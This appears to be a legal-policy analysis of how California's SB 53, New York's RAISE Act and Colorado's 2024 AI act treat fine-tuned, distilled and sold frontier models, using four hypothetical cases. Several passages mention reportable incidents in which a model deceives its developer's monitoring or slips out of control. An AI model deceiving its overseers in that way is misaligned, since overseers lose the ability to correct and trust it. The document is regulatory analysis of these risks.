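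If a customer downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model, and the tuned copy then carries out a cyberattack on its own that does $2 billion of damage, the original developer arguably must report it. Deploying a model includes making it available for modification, so the developer's release of the weights may have materially contributed to the damage even though someone else changed them. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but it has no exclusion for modified copies. The phrase "pertaining to" also requires only a loose connection, and an attack by a tuned copy seems to pertain to the model that gave it most of its abilities.

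However, SB 53 requires a developer to report only incidents that pertain to its own frontier models, and a copy that someone else has altered and runs on their own machines is arguably no longer the developer's. The copy may also have become too specialised to be a foundation model, in which case it isn't a frontier model either. The developer could also argue that the particular modification was unforeseeable. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 supports either side. SB 1047 expressly mentioned derivatives and SB 53 does not, which suggests that the legislature dropped them. But SB 1047 also limited incident reporting to derivatives that the developer controlled, and SB 53 doesn't contain that limit.

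The case for reporting is somewhat stronger when the base model's abilities clearly helped cause a disaster. The reports are meant to warn the government about dangerous capabilities, and one found in a tuned copy may be present in thousands of other copies. Reporting also does the developer fairly little harm, since both laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. If the attacker's training supplied the dangerous ability, the original developer has a much better argument that the incident concerns someone else's model.

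Most harm from a modified copy will be far below the catastrophic level. A copy that injures three people could still be involved in an incident of the first or third kind, since one injury is enough for either. The first kind requires unauthorised modification, which may depend on the developer's licence. A modification is authorised if the licence allows any change, but if the customer removed safeguards that the licence required them to keep, one can argue that the modification was unauthorised. A stricter licence would then give the original developer more incidents to report. The opposing argument is that the drafters meant break-ins and theft, since the same item covers access to the weights and their exfiltration.

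The third item, loss of control, is simpler because it does not specify who must have lost control. Its wording covers a customer who loses control of a tuned copy, though it is still unclear whose model that copy was. The fourth item rarely applies to a downloaded copy, because the deception must be directed at the frontier developer's controls, and the original developer usually has no controls on the customer's machines.

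A developer also has to find out about an incident before it can report it. A vendor that hosts the tuned model may notice an incident through its monitoring, while a company that published its model's weights may learn of one from the news. OpenAI's framework lists both monitoring and news reports as sources, along with user complaints, notices from regulators and reviews of activity outside its own platform. Both states allow members of the public to report incidents, so a modifier with no duty to report can still do so.

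### Deadlines and penalties

The New York State Senate kept California's definitions in the final RAISE Act but shortened the ordinary deadline and raised the penalty for repeat violations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
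| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million |

If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027, its New York report is due by noon on 4 March and its California report by 16 March. If people are still in danger, it must alert an appropriate authority by noon on 2 March. New York's reporting period may start earlier than California's, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. This matters for modified copies because it may take weeks to establish which model was involved in an attack. In practice, a developer with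 customers nationwide will have to report within 72 hours.

Only large frontier developers face these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. In California, safety staff can still sue a smaller frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation.

In both states, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. The first version of New York's bill prohibited deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million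 for later ones. The reduction from SB 1047 is even larger, since that bill based fines on a percentage of computing cost and would have allowed a first fine of about $52 million against the vendor in Case A.

### New York's clause on blaming someone else

The RAISE Act provides that nothing in it prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. An original developer could therefore argue that a customer who removed its model's safeguards may be responsible, but the clause provides no basis for accepting that argument.

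The clause also offers developers limited protection from the act's own penalties, because those are for failures of disclosure and compliance. If a developer knew of a reportable incident and did not report it, the customer's guilt is no defence. The drafting history supports this reading, since the first version also let the developer blame others for harm resulting from "a violation of this article", and the final text omits those words. The clause matters more in an ordinary negligence suit, because the act leaves other legal duties in place. SB 53 has no such clause, but it does not stop a developer from making the same argument.

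New York's first text gave developers much stronger protection. It attributed harm inflicted by a human being to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer who published weights with weak safeguards might have met the first and third conditions, but would have had a good argument that a mass-casualty attack was not a *probable* consequence of publication. The final act requires only a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's conduct will materially contribute to the harm. It therefore covers more harm caused by other people, but imposes only reporting duties and smaller fines for it.

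### Selling the model

Under the first version of New York's legislation, a company that bought all rights to a frontier model would have become the large developer, with all the accompanying duties, even if it had never trained such a model and however little it had spent on computing. The seller would have had to transfer full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and keep none. Granting an ordinary commercial licence or publishing the weights would not have transferred these duties.

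The final RAISE Act has no such rule, and SB 53 never had one. Both define a frontier developer as someone who trained the model or began training it. The manufacturer did neither, so it can release the model without a transparency report. The laboratory is still a frontier developer because it trained the model, but it no longer deploys it, and after a complete sale the model is hardly one of "its" frontier models for incident reporting. It is therefore possible that no one has to report an incident. If the manufacturer trains the model further, its status under these laws depends on whose computing counts.

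New York's final text instead deals with a sale through a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, offices, contacts and major owners. Major owners are those who hold at least 5 percent of a privately held company, or did in the previous five years, and those who hold at least 50 percent of a publicly traded one. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes.

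After a complete sale, it is hard to tell who has to file a disclosure statement. The duty falls on large frontier developers. The manufacturer isn't one, and a laboratory that no longer works with any frontier model doesn't need a statement. The regulator could try to fine the manufacturer, since it can fine "any person" $1,000 a day for developing, deploying or operating a "large frontier model" without a statement. But the act doesn't define a large frontier model, and the fine is for lacking a disclosure that the section requires, which most naturally refers back to large frontier developers. The first text's rule was clearer and would have left someone responsible.

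If someone buys a whole frontier developer rather than just its model, the developer keeps its duties because it is still the company that trained the model. After SpaceX bought Cursor, for example, Cursor was still the company that had trained its models. A large developer must also update its statement to show the new owner.

### The duties in Cases A and C

The vendor in **Case A** is a frontier developer, assumed here to be a large one. It published a transparency report when it released the base model. When it gives the employer access to the tuned model, it again makes a version of its model available to a third party, so it probably deploys that version too. It needs a new report only if the version is substantially modified. Tuning on hiring records with 10^21 operations is almost certainly not a substantial modification, and it would not be one under Google's test.

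The answer could be different if a customer used the vendor's service to train the model on a large collection of virology data, because the result might have new capabilities relevant to biological weapons. The duty falls on the frontier developer that deploys a substantially modified version, regardless of who chose the training data, so the vendor would have good reason to identify such jobs before it returns the tuned model.

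Neither law requires the vendor to report that the hiring tool ranks applicants unfairly. But the vendor must report an incident in which the tuned model deceives the vendor's monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Because the model runs on the vendor's machines, the vendor would struggle to argue that the incident was someone else's.

In **Case C**, the modifier has these duties only on the weaker, inherited-compute reading. It would then have to publish a transparency report before or when it released its model, whether that model counts as a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A company that spends $69 million on further training presumably expects meaningful new capabilities, so it would struggle to deny that the modification is substantial.

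If the modifier had revenue of $500 million or less, it would have to provide only the short report and incident reports, and it would face no fine for omitting them. If it had more revenue, it would need its own framework, summaries of its risk assessments and, in New York, a disclosure statement. Neither law requires the original developer to share unpublished test results with the modifier, so the modifier might have to repeat much of the testing on a model it did not design.

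If the modifier counts as a frontier developer, it would clearly have to report an incident involving the modified model. The original developer might have to report it too, because neither law releases one frontier developer when another also has a duty. On the stronger reading, however, the modifier isn't a frontier developer, and any duty to report would fall only on the original developer, which may know the least about what happened.

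## Distillation and cheap further training: what compute thresholds miss

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated some models as frontier models even though their own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Its main definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The New York State Senate text also covered any model distilled from one of those models if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The final act does not include the distillation clause.

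"Compute cost" meant only the market price of the computing in the "final training run", so the $6 million the company spent distilling the smaller model in Case D did not necessarily make it a frontier model under the clause. If $1.2 million of that went on trial runs and the teacher's outputs, the final run cost $4.8 million and the model fell outside the definition.

The company would have had no duties in either case. The 2025 text imposed duties on a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company would have needed 17 projects the size of Case D to reach that figure.

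The clause therefore mattered mainly to companies that were already large developers. The vendor in Case A, whose base model would have cost $521 million, could not have released a $6 million distilled version without a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards. Distilled models are common. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples, and Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, describes the whole Gemini Flash series as distilled from larger Gemini models. But few models at the time were large enough to count as the teacher under the clause. In a mid-2025 list by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimated training compute above 10^26 operations, and Epoch called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

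The clause would also have affected Case D indirectly. A large developer would have had to describe how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Since a distilled model could be a frontier model, the teacher's developer would have had to consider, before releasing the teacher, what distillers might do with it.

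### What counted as distillation

The 2025 text defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. Traditional distillation fits this description because the smaller model learns to copy the larger model's replies, but some newer distillation methods are harder to classify.

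*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with guidance from a teacher model. In one experiment, the student had about 4 billion weights and the teacher about 8 billion. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities helped determine how the student's weights changed. A developer could argue that this is reinforcement learning, which engineers usually distinguish from supervised learning. New York's attorney general could reply that the teacher's probabilities serve the same purpose as example answers, and I expect a court would find that persuasive.

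The reply is weaker when a larger model only grades finished answers. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a continued-training project, describes using a language model as a judge to score answers during reinforcement learning. If the judge were a larger frontier model, its scores would help train a smaller model without giving it examples to copy.

The bill also did not say how to compare the two models for "similar or equivalent capabilities", and it did not mention breadth. The model in Case D may match its teacher in one area, such as chemistry, and be much worse at everything else. Bores, the bill's sponsor, said in *The RAISE Act*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the student should perform similarly to the original and be as broad. On that view, a narrow model would not be covered, even if its narrow skill were the dangerous one.

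The student also had to be smaller than the teacher, and the teacher had to meet the main definition of a frontier model. The clause therefore did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model. A company using a closed teacher might not be able to check either condition.

### Why New York added the clause and then dropped it

Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese company that had released a model competitive with American ones at a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. In *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a supporter of the New York bill called its treatment of distillation the biggest difference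 from earlier bills modelled on SB 1047.

Bores acknowledged that the clause would have missed the DeepSeek model that had attracted attention, because he believed its OpenAI teacher model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He said a future version would have to meet all the requirements, but confirmed in the same interview that this would apply only if DeepSeek had also spent $100 million on frontier models. As an example of reaching that total, he described a company making twenty distilled models at $5 million each. His interviewer recalled that DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $6 million for its V3 model, so the bill's financial test would have exempted the kind of inexpensive competitor that had prompted the clause.

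The $5 million condition moved during drafting. An earlier version published by the New York State Senate included it in the definition of a large developer, and some later summaries, including Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), still describe it that way. A commenter on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act* explained why a minimum cost for distillation is useful, using the example of a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models. Without the minimum, an intern's distillation project costing a few hundred dollars might bring the fund under the act. The example overstates the danger, since only spending on frontier models counted towards the $100 million, but a minimum did keep trivial projects out of the definition.

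The public documents give no specific reason for dropping the clause in 2026. The second bill, which Bores also sponsored, removed it along with the rest of the original article, as the New York State Assembly summary shows. SB 53 had no such clause, so the most likely explanation is that the negotiators gave it up as part of the agreement to match California. Governor Hochul's complaint about a lack of "adequate specificity" fits the clause well, but there is no evidence that she had it in mind.

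Her memorandum did address changes by other companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it said that a developer reporting an incident with a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of its own knowledge. This somewhat supports the view that original developers may have to report incidents involving models that others have modified, although the memorandum qualifies its reference to such reports with "if any".

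Under both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the company in **Case D** is not a frontier developer, because its run used at most 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 3.5 percent of the threshold. Reading the laws to count inherited compute would not change this, because that reading adds the compute used to train a model the company has modified, and this company trained new weights. If it had started from someone else's small open-weight model, the inherited-compute reading would add that model's operations, but still not the teacher's.

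The same reasoning applies when a laboratory distils its own frontier model. Because the smaller model has newly trained weights, it is more naturally read as a separate model, though a regulator could argue that it is a "substantially modified version" of the larger one and needs a transparency report. The loss of clear coverage for distilled models is probably the main practical drawback of removing the clause.

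Federal proposals mostly treat distillation as theft. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the aim of a bill in Congress against unauthorised distillation, citing three concerns: foreign competitors avoid research costs, hostile governments gain military applications, and distilled models may keep a frontier model's abilities without its safeguards. Only the third would also apply to a company that had permission from the teacher model's owner. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that federal policy recognises legitimate distillation, including for open-weight models.

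### How well compute predicts the effect of a change

For models trained from scratch, compute is a reasonable guide to ability. Epoch AI tested this by estimating models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone, then comparing the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 operations but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24.

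Epoch did not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. It thought their scores might relate differently to training compute because they use much more compute to answer. Modifiers can now train existing models to work this way, so the relationship is least dependable for the modified models most relevant to this section.

The type of further training seems to matter at least as much as the amount. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarises research on reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check, which makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt. But when models get many attempts at each problem and need only one to succeed, the original model does as well or better. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, whereas distillation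 can give a model new reasoning skills.

If that is right, the modifier in Case C could use 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and add fewer new abilities than the company in Case D adds with less than a tenth as many operations. However, greater reliability can also be dangerous, because someone who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one gains little from a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and much more from one that usually succeeds.

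Even a single training run can improve some abilities more than others. In reinforcement learning on research tasks, the smaller *Thomson* model's score for the understandability of its reports rose from about 0.91 to 0.95, while its completeness score stayed almost flat until late in the run. Both scores came from the same number of operations, so a regulator could not have used that number to predict which ability would improve.

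The training method also affects how much computing a given improvement takes. In the *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* experiment, running the larger teacher model slightly increased the computing needed, in theory, for each unit of training. But the student model soon learned to give shorter answers like its teacher's, and after the early stage each step took less time than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer that uses such a method may report fewer operations even if it changes the model at least as much.

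Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a rough guide to what a commercial modifier can buy. Cursor's share of the training, about 2.2 × 10^25 operations on the estimate given earlier, would cost $38 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. According to The Decoder, the model matched two leading closed models on benchmarks. Yet its total compute was probably no more than about half the 10^26 threshold. But Cursor trained it specifically for programming, so the benchmark results are poor evidence of its abilities in other fields, such as biology.

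In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that cheap improvements were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Those estimates concerned much older models, and the newer results don't provide a replacement figure. Inexpensive fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, which increases the risk without making the model more capable.

Some changes need no training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as one above it if its user uses enough computing on each answer, though a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. The paper suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long computation. Case D's model could exceed the lower threshold if its developer had trained it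 this way and the distillation run counted as its initial training.

### How many models exceed the threshold

There is no complete public count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because many developers do not disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slower scenario and about 80 in its faster one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

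The Epoch figures cover only notable models and treat a base model and its later versions as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The number of modified versions that could raise questions under SB 53 or the RAISE Act may therefore be much larger than the Epoch figures.

A threshold that moves with the industry would keep the number of covered models steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. But models that were no less dangerous than before would stop being regulated just because other companies had built bigger ones. Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations would put the cut-off at 4.6 × 10^25, below the compute used for the finished models in Cases B and C. If the largest run then grew by a factor of 4.6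 each year, as in Epoch's middle scenario, Case B's model would fall below the cut-off after one year and Case C's after two.

### The case for thresholds

A company can work out its training compute before it starts. *Thomson* uses the European Union's method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve, and the length of the run in seconds. For 1,000 chips of the kind assumed in the four cases, running for 100 days, the result is

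1,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

Case D's whole budget is $6 million, which covers 2.4 million chip-hours at $2.50 each. The company can't test a model's capabilities until it has at least partly trained the model.

Thresholds also spare small firms, since an ordinary start-up will not unintentionally spend $174 million on computing. Bores expected the 2025 bill to apply to fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. A growing number of models does not necessarily mean many more companies, since one laboratory can release several.

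A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a judgment about whether a model is dangerous. Two experts may disagree over what a biology test proves, but they should get nearly the same total from the same compute records, though those records are hard to obtain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order established an independent technical way to check reported compute, or to detect developers who avoid a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning. Outside estimates are too imprecise to settle close cases. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, and an error by a factor of 2.2 could put it over the 10^26 threshold.

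Even a careful developer has to estimate compute. *Thomson* separately counts the 32 chips that ran its judge model, which a less careful report could leave out. Its estimate for the larger model relies partly on chip-use rates measured while training the smaller one. Such uncertainty matters near a threshold, but it is too small for Case D's 3.5 × 10^24 to be mistaken for 10^26.

Defenders of thresholds generally do not claim that compute alone is enough. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that some sympathetic writers also want capability tests and monitoring after release. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a frontier-level model below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model, or use more computing power when the model answers. Thresholds are much more convincing as a way to decide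 whom a regulator should look at first than as proof that everyone below the line can be left alone.

Lowering the threshold would cover more modifiers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, one of which would prohibit training above 10^24 operations in total or 10^23 after the initial training. Case D would exceed the first limit if the company used its full budget, and Cases B and C would exceed both. That proposal is for a treaty banning such training. If a state used limits this low to trigger paperwork, its law would cover far more companies but would still not cover the employer in Case A.

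### Other tests for modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare several ways to decide which modifiers should have duties. One is to measure the modifier's compute as a share of the original model's. For example, an original developer might have to block fine-tuning or make extra checks once that share reaches 10 percent. For regulating modifiers directly, they suggest 10 percent of the law's own compute threshold instead, which would be 10^25 operations if the threshold were 10^26.

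The results for the four cases differ considerably, including under the European Commission's one-third test.

| Test | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change uses over 10% of the original model's compute | No | Yes (120%) | Yes (20%) | No (under 3.5% of the teacher's) |
| Change uses over one third of the original model's compute | No | Yes | No | No |
| Original model is over 10^26 and the change is over 10^25 | No | No | Yes | No |
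| Modified model is much more capable than the original in a dangerous area | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely, compared with the teacher |

A threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute is as easy to calculate as a fixed one, provided the modifier knows the original figure. But it also misses modifications that use little compute, and a modifier can deliberately stay just below it.

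A capability test is closer to the actual concern. It could require a modifier to act if the modified model performs much better on dangerous tasks, or if the original developer's evidence of safety no longer applies. Williams and colleagues compare this with aviation, where a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must show how the change affects the whole aircraft, and regulators treat minor and major changes differently. The disadvantages are the cost of testing and that the modifier may learn it has duties only after finishing the work.

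A test for distilled models would have to measure what the new model can do in absolute terms, or compare it with other models of its size. Case D's model is probably weaker than its teacher, so a test for improvement over the teacher would find none.

Williams and colleagues propose combining the tests. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. Such reasons would include heavy use of compute, a warning from the original developer, and a large gain on dangerous tasks. The modifier would then have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

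This would cover someone who deliberately spends a small sum to remove a model's safeguards, whom none of the compute tests would cover. It would miss Case B, because the original model used only 5 × 10^25 operations and would not be regulated. Its treatment of Case D would depend on whether distillation counts as modifying the teacher. It would also rely on modifiers to judge their own risks, and some will do so badly or dishonestly.

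The remaining option is to put duties on the original developer alone. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on checks that many vendors already make. In Case D, those checks would help only if the teacher model's developer hosted that model. Williams and colleagues add that a developer might use a separate subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law bars the developer from doing, and that the regulator might have no power to act directly against a dangerous modifier.

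They would still start there, and add duties for modifiers if evidence of harm accumulates. Writing in 2025, they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modified models causing harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was to blame. The shortage of cases is a fair reason not to regulate thousands of small firms at once, but a weaker reason to wait when the possible harm is catastrophic. Modifiers also now have strong models to start from. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities.

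## When a deployer became a developer under Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's first AI act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), regulated systems based on the decisions they helped make and had no compute threshold. A company that changed an AI system became a developer if the change created a new risk of discrimination.

### Which systems and companies the act covered

A system was "high-risk" if, in use, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, work, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a system could be high-risk even if a human made the final choice. The act excluded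 systems meant for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded chatbots whose usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

A deployer was anyone doing business in Colorado who used a high-risk system. A developer was anyone doing business there who developed an AI system or "intentionally and substantially" modified one, so a company could be both.

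Nearly all the developer duties concerned high-risk systems. The main exception was a duty to tell consumers they were dealing with an AI system when this wasn't obvious. If the companies in Cases B, C and D had offered Coloradans a chatbot, they would probably have owed that disclosure and little else, unless the model was also meant for decisions such as hiring or lending.

### When a change counted

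An intentional and substantial modification was a deliberate change to an AI system that resulted in "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

Despite the word "substantial", the definition set no minimum size for the change or the risk. New instructions or a new data source could be enough even if the model's weights stayed the same, but months of further training did not count if they created no such risk. Because the risk only had to be foreseeable, the attorney general would not have had to prove that the company knew of it or that anyone had lost a job.

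The word "new" is the hardest to apply. Suppose a tool already had a foreseeable tendency to mark down older applicants, and a modifier's changes doubled the effect. On a literal reading, the risk is larger but not new. The attorney general could have argued that the modifier's data was a separate source of risk, and the word "any" supports that broader reading.

The act made an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use. A change fell within it only if it met all four of these conditions:

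1. the system continued to learn after a deployer received it or began using it;
2. the change resulted from that learning;
3. the deployer, or its contractor, had determined the change in advance when it completed its initial impact assessment;
4. the system's technical documentation included the change.

For example, an employer might have a ranking tool that updates itself every month from recruiters' decisions. If the initial assessment and the documentation described this, the monthly updates would not have made anyone a developer, even if they foreseeably introduced a new bias. The exception would not have covered a move to a different base model, or the addition of a data source that the assessment had not mentioned, such as staff appraisals. A description of the data, the schedule and the limits on the updates was presumably enough, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what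 a model will learn, and the exception would almost never have applied if that were required.

### What a developer owed

The developer of a high-risk system had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in the system's "intended and contracted uses". It also had three more specific duties:

- **Documentation.** It had to give deployers and other developers an account of the system's foreseeable uses, training data, limitations and testing for discrimination, with enough detail for a deployer to assess the system's impact.
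- **A public statement.** It had to list the types of high-risk system it supplied and explain how it managed their risks, and to update the statement within 90 days of modifying one of them.
- **Notices.** It had to tell the attorney general and all known deployers about risks of discrimination within 90 days of finding, through its own tests, that the system had caused discrimination or probably had. A credible report of discrimination from a deployer started the same 90-day period.

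A developer that was the only user of its system had fewer duties. It had to produce the documentation only if it provided the system to an unaffiliated deployer, so a company could share a tool with its subsidiaries without writing any. The public statement covered systems that the developer made available to others, so it probably did not have to include a purely internal tool. The developer still had the duty of care and the duty to notify the attorney general.

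Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Individuals could not sue under it, but they kept their rights under other discrimination laws. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework.

### What a modification meant for a deployer

A deployer had substantial duties even if it did not become a developer. It had to use reasonable care, run a risk-management programme and assess each high-risk system's impact at first use and every year afterwards. It had to notify people before using a system to help make a decision about them. If the decision went against them, it had to explain why and offer a chance to correct wrong data and appeal.

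When someone else, usually the vendor, made an intentional and substantial modification, the deployer needed a new impact assessment within 90 days of the new version's release. The assessment had to state how closely the deployer's use of the system had matched the developer's intended uses. The vendor had the same 90 days to update its public statement, so a deployer that relied on the statement could have learned of the modification on the day its own assessment was due.

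If the deployer made the change itself and created no new foreseeable risk, it remained only a deployer and did not need an extra assessment. Its next annual assessment still had to describe the kinds of data it had used to customise the system.

Training also affected an exemption for small businesses. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and a website statement about its systems. To qualify, it could not train the system on its own data, and the system could not keep learning from that data later. The deployer also had to use the system as the developer intended and pass on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied.

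The exemption did not depend on whether the training created any risk. For example, a 30-person firm that tuned a ranking tool on its own records would have lost the exemption even if the tuning made the tool fairer. The same firm could probably have kept it by writing its hiring criteria into the tool's instructions, because that is not training.

### Case A

The employer in Case A uses a tuned model to rank job applicants. If it does business in Colorado and some applicants live there, it is a deployer of a high-risk system, because the ranking assists in an employment decision and can change who gets an interview. The employer tuned the model deliberately, so it is also a developer if the tuning created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

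Tuning a model on past hiring decisions probably creates a new risk of discrimination. If the records show whom the employer hired, the model learns to give high scores to similar people. Where recruiters favoured younger applicants, the model can learn to do the same even if the employer deletes everyone's age, because graduation dates and career length reveal it. The base model may have its own biases, but it could not have learned this employer's habits. Tuning the model only on job descriptions, to make it write summaries in the company's format, probably would not create such a risk.

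The best evidence would be the records and a comparison of the model before and after tuning. Suppose the employer gives both versions the same 1,000 applications, half from women, with similar qualifications in both halves, and asks each version for the best 100. If the base model picks 49 women and the tuned model picks 31, the tuning has very likely introduced a bias. The employer could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or a graduation date and see whether the scores change.

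Such results would not settle the matter alone, because the act covered only *unlawful* differences and the attorney general would also have had to consider other discrimination law. A good result for sex and age would also show nothing about disability. But an employer that ran these tests before using the tool and found no difference would have had a fair argument that it was still only a deployer.

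The attorney general could also have argued that an employer who turned a vendor's general-purpose model into a hiring tool had "developed" a new AI system, whether or not the tuning added bias. The act did not define "develops", so it is hard to say whether this argument would have succeeded.

For an employer that kept the tool to itself, becoming a developer would have made surprisingly little difference.

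| Duty | Employer as deployer only | Employer as deployer and developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Yes | Yes, in both roles |
| Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Extra assessment within 90 days of its own tuning | No | Yes, if the tool was already in use |
| Notices, explanations and appeals for applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for other deployers | No | Only if it provides the tool to an unaffiliated company |
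| Notice to the attorney general | If it discovers that the tool has discriminated | Also if its tests show that the tool probably has |

Becoming a developer mattered much more to a company that supplied its tuned model to others. A recruitment firm that tuned the same model and licensed the result to 200 employers would have had to document it for all of them.

The vendor kept its duties when the employer became a developer. SB 1047 had a threshold at which responsibility was meant to pass to the modifier, but Colorado's act had no such transfer. It required developers to give documentation to "other" developers of the same system, so a system could have more than one developer. A vendor that marketed its model for hiring therefore owed the full set of developer duties.

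A vendor that sold only a general-purpose model had a better defence. Its duty of care was limited to intended and contracted uses, and its terms might have prohibited using the model for hiring decisions. But a vendor that accepted hiring records and ran the tuning job would have struggled to argue that it never contracted for that use.

### Why general-purpose models were difficult

A company can test a hiring tool for the risk of discrimination by looking at the people it ranks. A general-purpose model has no such group to examine until someone chooses a use for it. Improving the model's ability to read long documents might make it better at translating contracts but also more likely to penalise job applicants with unusual careers. The act did not specify which possible uses a company had to consider when judging whether its change had created a foreseeable risk.

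The original bill had dealt with general-purpose models separately. The Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) would have counted a change to such a model as a modification if it affected the model's compliance, materially changed its purpose or created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Turning a general model into a hiring tool changes its purpose, so the employer in Case A would have been a developer without needing to test for bias. The amendment would also have required the original developer to explain the model's abilities and limitations to companies building on it, with an exemption for open-source models.

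According to the law blog Byte Back (2024), legislators removed the section on general-purpose models to narrow the bill and address concerns. The Colorado Senate's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), proposed by the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, kept only the discrimination test. This spared developers of general-purpose models much paperwork, but it left modifiers with a harder test and a weaker claim to the information they needed to apply it.

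### Attempts to rewrite the test

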